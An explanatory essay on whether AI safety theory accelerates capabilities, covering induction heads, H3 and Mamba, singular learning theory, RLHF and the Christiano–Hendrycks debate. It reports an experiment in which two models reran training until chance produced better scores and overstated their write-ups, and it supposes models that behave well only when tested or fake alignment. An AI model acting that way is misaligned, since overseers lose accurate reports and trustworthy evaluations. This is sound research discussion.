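By 2023, Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research, meaning work that makes models better at tasks of any kind, because it did not want to speed up progress. Its definition included work that makes language models more efficient, so it would probably have covered the 2018 and 2020 papers. Anthropic divided its alignment work into two other categories. One covered new methods for training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The other, alignment science, covered tests of whether models really are aligned, including research on what happens inside them.

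### Induction heads

Anthropic publishes research on interpretability, the study of what a trained network is computing. One of the company's findings influenced the design of later models through outside researchers.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, studied how language models use the earlier part of a text to predict the rest. Each attention layer contains several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in different ways. An induction head continues patterns that have already appeared. If a story mentions "Zora Lindqvist" and "Zora" comes up again a page later, the head finds the first "Zora" and makes the word after it, "Lindqvist", more likely.

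This takes two steps. A head in an earlier layer adds a record of the previous token to each token, so "Lindqvist" is marked as following "Zora". The induction head then finds a token whose record matches the current token and copies it. It can do this with a name the model never saw in training.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is late in a text than near its beginning. This difference grew suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads could form also shifted the sudden improvement. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was weaker.

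These results come from experiments, so they are not deep learning theory in the strict sense. The motive for this research is clearer than the motive for the scaling work. Anthropic hopes to inspect networks much as programmers review code, and to recognize a model that only pretends to be aligned.

### From recall tests to H3 and Mamba

The work that attention requires grows with the square of a text's length. State space models avoid this by reading the text in order and keeping a memory of fixed size. For each token they calculate

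new memory = A × old memory + B × input

output = C × new memory + D × input

where A, B, C and D are matrices. The cost grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were worse at language than Transformers.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They chose the tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that skills like these account for most in-context learning. In the first, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In the second, called associative recall, it reads pairs such as a 2, c 4, b 3, d 1, then sees "a" again and has to answer 2. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state space models, and H3 is the one the researchers designed in response.

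| Accuracy (%) | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not reliably recall which token had followed an earlier one, or compare tokens that were far apart. H3 adds both abilities. It has one memory that holds the last few tokens, shifting them one place at each step, and another that can hold information for the whole text. Multiplications between them act as gates. For example, if the text contains the pair "a 2", the first memory still holds "a" when the 2 arrives, so a gate stores the 2 in the second memory. When "a" appears again, another gate outputs the 2.

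The researchers then trained models with about 125 million weights on ordinary text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary Transformer scored 20.6. Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap between Gated State Spaces and the Transformer. With two attention layers added to each, both models beat the Transformer, and H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank to 0.2. A little attention can apparently supply most of the missing recall, so the lesson from induction heads mattered much less in a hybrid.

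*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) built on H3 and again used induction heads as a test. Earlier state space models updated their memory the same way for every token. If such a model keeps 90% of its memory at each step, 12% is left after 20 irrelevant tokens. In Mamba, the update depends on the current token, so the model can keep nearly all of its memory through irrelevant tokens and clear it when the subject changes. A Mamba model with 3 billion weights matched Transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size.

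Some large models use architectures that build on this work. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026), a paper on compressing hybrid models, cites Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which combines Mamba layers with attention. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that Moonshot released in July 2026, is less directly connected. Moonshot said its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). The company's technical post describes Kimi K3 as built on Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot introduced in 2025 as an extension of Gated DeltaNet. Other researchers had developed Gated DeltaNet as an improvement on Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. Each step added other ideas, so the contribution from induction heads may be very small.

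Similar designs would probably have appeared without Anthropic's paper, and probably not much later. Associative recall was an older test, and in the experiments by Fu and colleagues it alone revealed a weakness in both earlier models. Mamba's control over its memory resembles the gates of an LSTM, and Gu and Dao chose part of their formula because of that connection. Fu, Gu, Dao and their colleagues were trying to build better models from the start, whereas the gain was a by-product of Anthropic's work that others turned into a method.

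### Singular learning theory and Timaeus

Induction heads also helped inspire developmental interpretability, which studies how structures form inside a network during training. Its supporters compare it to developmental biology, in which researchers understand an animal by following its growth from an embryo. These supporters hope to detect when a dangerous ability or value begins to form, so developers can intervene or stop training. The research organization Timaeus launched in 2023 to pursue this approach together with singular learning theory.

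The theory gives a reason to expect sudden changes. Learning favors the solution with the lowest value of n × L + λ × log n, the formula introduced earlier. Suppose a simple solution has a loss L of 0.5 and a complexity λ of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.4 and a complexity of 100.

| Examples (n) | Simple solution | Accurate solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 1,091 | simple |
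| 100,000 | 50,115 | 41,151 | accurate |

The totals cross at about 8,100 examples, where the learner switches abruptly from one solution to the other. But this switch happens as the learner receives more data, whereas developers watch a single network change from one training step to the next. In 2023, the founders of developmental interpretability conjectured that the two kinds of change are linked, which researchers had checked in detail only for a small artificial model. One critic doubted that the formation of induction heads was a phase transition in the physicist's sense, since a loss curve can bend sharply for other reasons.

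When it launched, Timaeus acknowledged that progress in either field could speed up AI capabilities in the medium term. It asked other alignment researchers for advice and promised to set up institutional arrangements for handling the risk. It also acknowledged that drawing more scientists into alignment might speed up capabilities, but argued that scientists were already becoming interested as the dangers grew more visible. Jesse Hoogland, one of its founders, equated alignment techniques with capability techniques in his 2025 paper.

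There is little sign so far that the risk has materialized. None of the 36 innovations that Barnett lists for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 comes from singular learning theory, and no developer appears to have publicly reported using it to design a large training run. It is unclear how reassuring this is. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory years before language models became important, and it had little visible effect on how people trained networks. But Timaeus has existed for only about three years, and μP came four years after some of the studies of random networks that led to it.

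A similar disagreement arose over Neel Nanda's interpretability work on grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. A critic suggested that other researchers might build on his explanation to make networks generalize sooner. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability worried him least because it concerned toy models far from the frontier. He added that any effect on capabilities would be indirect and very hard to predict.

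### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, probably had a much larger effect than either kind of interpretability. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. The formula behind the 73% prediction comes from the statistics of paired comparisons and does not describe how a neural network learns, so RLHF is an engineering method rather than a product of deep learning theory.

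Christiano saw RLHF as a first step toward methods in which AI systems help people judge work too complicated for them to check alone. His colleagues completed a first RLHF project with language models in 2019, and others at OpenAI later applied the method to the company's products. The safety goal was hard to separate from usefulness, because a model that does what people want is also a better product. Anthropic maintains that RLHF was real safety research, and suggests that its commercial value may encourage developers to invest more in safety.

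People disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success in late 2022. One critic called RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT's effect on competition equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano gave more weight to the conversational design, the easy access and two years of progress that the public hadn't noticed. He expected ordinary fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He cited comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, one tuned with RLHF and one without it, which showed a real but modest difference. This suggests the critic's figure gives RLHF too much credit, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can separate their effects on the public.

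Christiano also argued that other developers would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. The AI company Conjecture objects to this kind of defence in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, arguing that its downsides are much greater than they seem. Conjecture is right that an inevitable method can still speed up AI by arriving early. The size of the effect depends on how much earlier the method arrives, which neither side has measured.

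### Hidden successes and failures

These cases are not a representative sample. People discuss scaling laws and RLHF because they turned out to matter, and nobody has counted the safety papers that had no effect on capabilities. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate what share of safety research speeds up AI, or how large the average effect is. They do show that the effect can be large when safety researchers build or scale a method themselves. There is much less evidence that theory speeds up AI. Of these contributions, only the gradient noise scale both involved a derivation about training and guided the training of a frontier model, and it was openly intended to make training more efficient.

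Secrecy makes these links harder to find. We know about the one from induction heads to H3 because university researchers published their design and cited the work that inspired it. An engineer at a company could have learned the same lesson and changed a model without disclosing it. Anthropic's 2023 policy makes such links especially hard to see, because the company might publish an interpretability result without revealing any improvement to Claude that came from it.

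Open developers describe their training methods in detail, so the lack of any reported use of singular learning theory is better evidence about them than about closed developers. Secrecy may limit the harm from a capability gain, because competitors have to rediscover an improvement that one company keeps to itself. But this protection is weaker when that company is already at the frontier, as Anthropic is.

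## What the record implies for the risk of theoretical safety work

Some people worry that theoretical research on AI safety will help developers build dangerous systems sooner. One reply is that theory has contributed so little to frontier models that the risk must be low. That argument needs four premises: that theory has rarely sped up AI progress, that theorists motivated by safety are no more likely to speed it up than other theorists, that the future will resemble the past, and that the safety benefit is worth whatever acceleration remains.

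The evidence on μP, optimizers and theories of scaling supports the claim that derivations have rarely sped up progress by much. But rare events can make up a large part of a risk, and there is much less evidence for the other premises.

### Rare gains and expected acceleration

Suppose each safety theory paper has a 1% chance of leading to a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2, and a 0.1% chance of leading to one with a gain of 3.7, the estimated gain from Chinchilla's rule. Suppose also that effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and better methods, grows 12-fold a year. The table converts each gain into time with the same formula as before.

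| Gain | Time saved if it happens | Assumed chance per paper | Expected time saved per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 27 days | 1% | 0.27 days |
| 3.7-fold | 192 days | 0.1% | 0.19 days |

The chances are illustrative assumptions. (With the 15-fold growth assumed for μP and Chinchilla, the times would be about 8% shorter.) The large gain is a tenth as likely, but it accounts for about 40% of the expected acceleration. If its chance were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, it would account for more than half.

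Nobody can tell such small chances apart by looking at the past. Suppose theorists have written 300 safety papers and none has led to a large gain. By a common statistical rule, if an event hasn't happened in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance is about 3/n. Here the limit is about 1% per paper, ten times the chance in the table. At that limit, large gains alone would save 1.9 days per paper. A clean record over a few hundred papers can't show that the risk is negligible.

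Lead time reduces these figures, because a paper's acceleration matters for safety only if, without the paper, developers would still lack the method when they build the first dangerous systems. If we assume a 25% chance of that, the expected acceleration from 100 papers falls from 46 days to about 12.

The table may also exaggerate what a derivation can do, because Chinchilla's rule came from measurements. The most favourable estimates for μP and Muon are about twofold, which would save 102 days at the same growth rate.

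Compute-equivalent gain leaves out increases in spending, which may have been the largest effect of the 2020 scaling law. A theory that convinced investors a much larger model would be worth the money could have a similar effect.

The chance of a large effect also varies between papers. The 2020 team worked at a company that was ready to train a much larger model, while most theorists have no connection to such a company. An average over all papers will therefore overstate the risk of most and understate the risk of a few.

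### Theory that both safety and training teams want

Developers and safety researchers would both like a theory that predicts the results of large training runs from small ones. Before an expensive run, developers want to know how capable the model will be, and safety researchers want to know whether it will be dangerous. Simon and colleagues list better training and firmer foundations for safety work among the goals of a mature theory, and add that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate.

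If a theory could predict when a model will acquire a particular skill during training, a safety team could use it to decide when to test for dangerous skills or when to stop training. Once the theory was published, a training team could also use it to find the text that makes useful skills appear sooner, whatever the theorist's motive.

This overlap is clear in the plans of Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from Timaeus and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in 2026, originally under the name Sequent. Its founders hope singular learning theory will reveal the "knobs" of training, meaning when and how developers can best influence a model's behaviour, and they expect other research to show how to set them. But a developer who knew how to find the stage of training that most affects honesty could use the same method to look for the stage that most affects programming ability.

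Other safety theory is less useful to a training team. Resolution also wants to prove that certain training methods lead to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour, given enough training and data. Such a proof wouldn't show how to reach the same performance with less compute. Resolution's founders are also interested in estimating the probability of very rare behaviour, whereas developers usually care more about average performance.

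The risk of theoretical safety work depends less on the theorist's motive than on the question studied, but motive can influence which questions theorists choose. Many academic theorists study simplified networks for their own sake. Safety theorists often want results that apply to frontier models, and they want them before those models become dangerous. This could make them more likely than other theorists to produce something developers can use.

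So far, they have had little success. Resolution's founders acknowledge that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. Several of them come from such a nonprofit, so they had no reason to understate its influence. But those nonprofits were small, and the founders hope to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. If Resolution changes how developers train frontier models, the record of the smaller groups will be a poor guide to the risk.

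Safety theorists can also hold back results that look dangerous. Resolution intends to publish openly by default, after a review for dual use. A review could catch a result with an obvious use in training, but it would probably miss one whose use appears only years later, as happened with the early studies of random networks behind μP.

### Why theory may become more useful

As final training runs become more expensive, developers have more reason to hire theorists and try out their results. A theory that saves 1% of the cost of a $100 million run saves $1 million. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the same percentage will be worth about $43 million three years later. The saving in compute will still be only 1%, so it will bring AI forward by no more than before.

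AI itself is also changing how companies do research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when it included models from other companies.

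METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because that evidence could help other developers.

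Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that compute deserves part of the credit. The argument uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

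(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Research labour includes work done by AI. If AI doubles this labour while compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If compute doubles too, progress becomes twice as fast.

The same formula can estimate how much theory could speed up research. A theory that made half of all experiments unnecessary would have the same effect as doubling R&D compute, so progress would be 1.37 times as fast. If software had been improving 3-fold a year, it would now improve about 4.5-fold, which is equivalent to finding an extra method with a 1.5-fold gain every year. There is no evidence that any existing theory makes nearly that many experiments unnecessary, but even a much smaller reduction would add up over time.

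In this formula, the 1.37-fold speed-up doesn't depend on how much labour a company has. In practice, the speed-up could grow as AI improves. If AI agents propose far more ideas than a company can test, more labour won't make up for the experiments it can't run. A theory that shows which ideas are worth testing then becomes more valuable.

Resolution is making a similar bet on alignment research. Its founders write that "theory unlocks higher automation" because it helps people judge which directions of automated research are promising. They plan to use proofs and experiments as separate checks to catch results that only look like progress.

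Some kind of check is necessary. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's did not improve performance. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results.

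Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data also failed to match it. So the models had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out. These results are compatible with METR's estimate, since AI can speed up human researchers without being able to do their whole job. Owen and Bye also warn that models are improving exceptionally fast.

A theory that predicted the size of an improvement in advance could have helped expose the lucky runs. But theorists usually prove results for simplified networks. Resolution's founders expect their own proofs to be for simplified networks too, so they would still want experiments to confirm the results.

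AI could also make theory much easier to produce. Resolution's founders say models can now do mathematical research, citing AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. If AI can quickly produce many derivations like the one behind μP, the number of useful results could rise even if most remain useless. Resolution's founders say, though, that models are still worse than the best human researchers at deciding which theorems are worth proving.

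Better AI could also reduce the need for theory by making trial and error more productive. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image network as quickly as possible. Two earlier models cut the time mostly by shortening training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. Fable got the best result, partly by making the program run more efficiently on the chip, which doesn't require a theory of how networks learn.

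If AI will soon produce theory by itself, a human theorist's result will come only shortly before AI would have found it, which would reduce both its effect on capabilities and its benefit for safety. Simon and colleagues, however, expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, and argue that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems. The safety benefit could then outlast the capability gain, because a developer can use a working formula that only an AI understands, while a person checking the AI's work needs to understand the reasons behind it.

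So past results are a weak guide to theory's future effect, and they seem more likely to understate than overstate it. But most of the reasons to think so are still forecasts, and the productivity of automated experiments is a serious reason to doubt them.

### The exchange between Christiano and Hendrycks

Safety theory may be worth doing even if it speeds up AI a little. In January 2023, Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, debated this trade-off for safety research in general in online comments.

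Christiano imagined a tenth of all AI researchers working on safety without worrying about advancing capabilities, and guessed that they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that 10% more people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on compute. Safety researchers would add less, since they aren't trying to speed things up. He called this a rough argument and recommended looking at the facts of each case.

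If a system is five years away, developers reach it about 18 days sooner when progress is 1% faster and about 53 days sooner when progress is 3% faster.

Christiano wanted to subtract the cost of acceleration from the benefit:

net value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. He preferred a project that produces 10 units of safety and 1 unit of acceleration to one that produces 1 unit of safety and no acceleration. By his formula, the first project is better whenever X is below 9. Judging projects only by their ratio of safety to acceleration would always favor the second, however little safety it produced.

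Hendrycks thought safety researchers should affect general capabilities as little as possible, and that in many areas they could do so without giving up useful work. He gave the example of research on adversarial robustness, which protects models against inputs designed to fool them. This research tends to lower ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, his measure of general capabilities in image recognition. He also considered it a safety goal to make models honest, meaning that they report what they believe, but a capability goal to make their beliefs more accurate.

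Christiano replied that unreliable and false answers were major obstacles to selling AI products, so even work on robustness and honesty could have a large commercial effect. Hendrycks agreed that safety has commercial value but thought this effect was very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. They disagreed partly about definitions, since Hendrycks was counting improvements in general abilities, while Christiano was also counting anything that made AI more useful in practice.

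They also disagreed about interpretability. Christiano thought it could often affect capabilities, while Hendrycks couldn't name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of it. Another participant suggested that interpretability might inspire better architectures and pointed to H3. H3 did influence Mamba, so this was partly right, but interpretability probably contributed little.

Hendrycks recommended measuring how a safety method affects capabilities instead of relying on intuition. This works for a method that researchers can apply to a model and test, but it works poorly for a theorem, which may not affect any benchmark until someone turns it into a method years later.

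Christiano's estimate has a different weakness because it averages over a large group and could miss a rare result with a very large effect. He also treated the most important case, earlier investment in scale, separately. He wrote that if people concerned about safety had sped up AI, they had done so almost entirely by getting the field to invest in scale sooner, especially through GPT-3. He considered this deliberate work on capabilities, not a side effect of safety research. If that work brought AI forward by even six months, it had about ten times the effect of a 1% speed-up over five years.

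He was also more sympathetic to the view that researchers shouldn't build larger models sooner just to study their safety. The capability gain is larger there because it is intentional, and much of the safety research could wait until others build such models. This objection applies to OpenAI's scaling work but not to most theory, which doesn't require training a frontier model.

Neither of them estimated how much an extra day of preparation would improve safety. Suppose an extra year would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The 12 days of acceleration from 100 papers would then raise the chance by about 0.03 points, or 1 in 3,000, and the papers would be worthwhile if their safety benefits together lowered it by more than that. The imagined record of 300 papers can't rule out a 1% chance of a large gain from each paper. If each paper did have that chance, the 100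 papers would raise the risk of a catastrophe by about 0.15 points, or 1 in 670.

A research programme could easily clear either bar if it succeeded, but not if it produced no usable safety results. The benefit also depends on what safety researchers can achieve without theory. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and largely preserved the models' general abilities.

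The agents could improve their methods step by step because public benchmarks already measured these failures. Where such benchmarks exist, theory may add little to automated trial and error. Its value would then depend on whether it helps with failures that are rare, hidden or likely to appear only in untested situations.

### Can theory help safety without improving capabilities?

If theory is too weak to help developers train better models, it may also be too weak to show whether a model is safe. If so, anyone who defends safety theory as harmless because it has no practical effect is also conceding that there is much less reason to fund it.

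One reply is that safety and training need different results, so a theory could add a lot to safety and very little to training. A developer looking for a good learning rate can run small trials, so even a correct theory may save little work. A safety team often has no such alternative. To show that a model behaves dangerously in fewer than one in a million conversations, for example, it would need about 3 million test conversations without a single failure, by the 3/n rule. Even then, the result would apply only if real conversations resembled the tests, and a model that can tell the difference might behave well only during tests.

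But safety work can also require a more reliable theory than training does. Developers can use a rule that is only roughly right because they soon see when it fails, as they did with μP's original rules. A safety team might learn that its theory was wrong only after the model had caused harm. Theories that can't reliably predict the best learning rate are a long way from being reliable enough for safety decisions.

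Some useful safety results don't require such precise predictions of training. A proof that a proposed way of supervising AI can't work would give developers a reason not to rely on it, and it wouldn't make their models much more capable. Resolution intends to look for such obstacles as well as solutions. Its founders chose to stay independent partly because they might need to speak out about what they find.

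Positive guarantees are harder to apply. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question too difficult to check alone. A theorist might prove that the best strategy for both sides is to argue honestly. Resolution plans to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible.

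A proof of this kind would do little to make training more efficient, so it carries little risk of improving capabilities. But as Resolution's founders point out, debate is useless if practical training never reaches the safe strategy. To find out whether it does, they need a theory of how networks learn. That theory is also the part of their plan most likely to help developers build more capable models.
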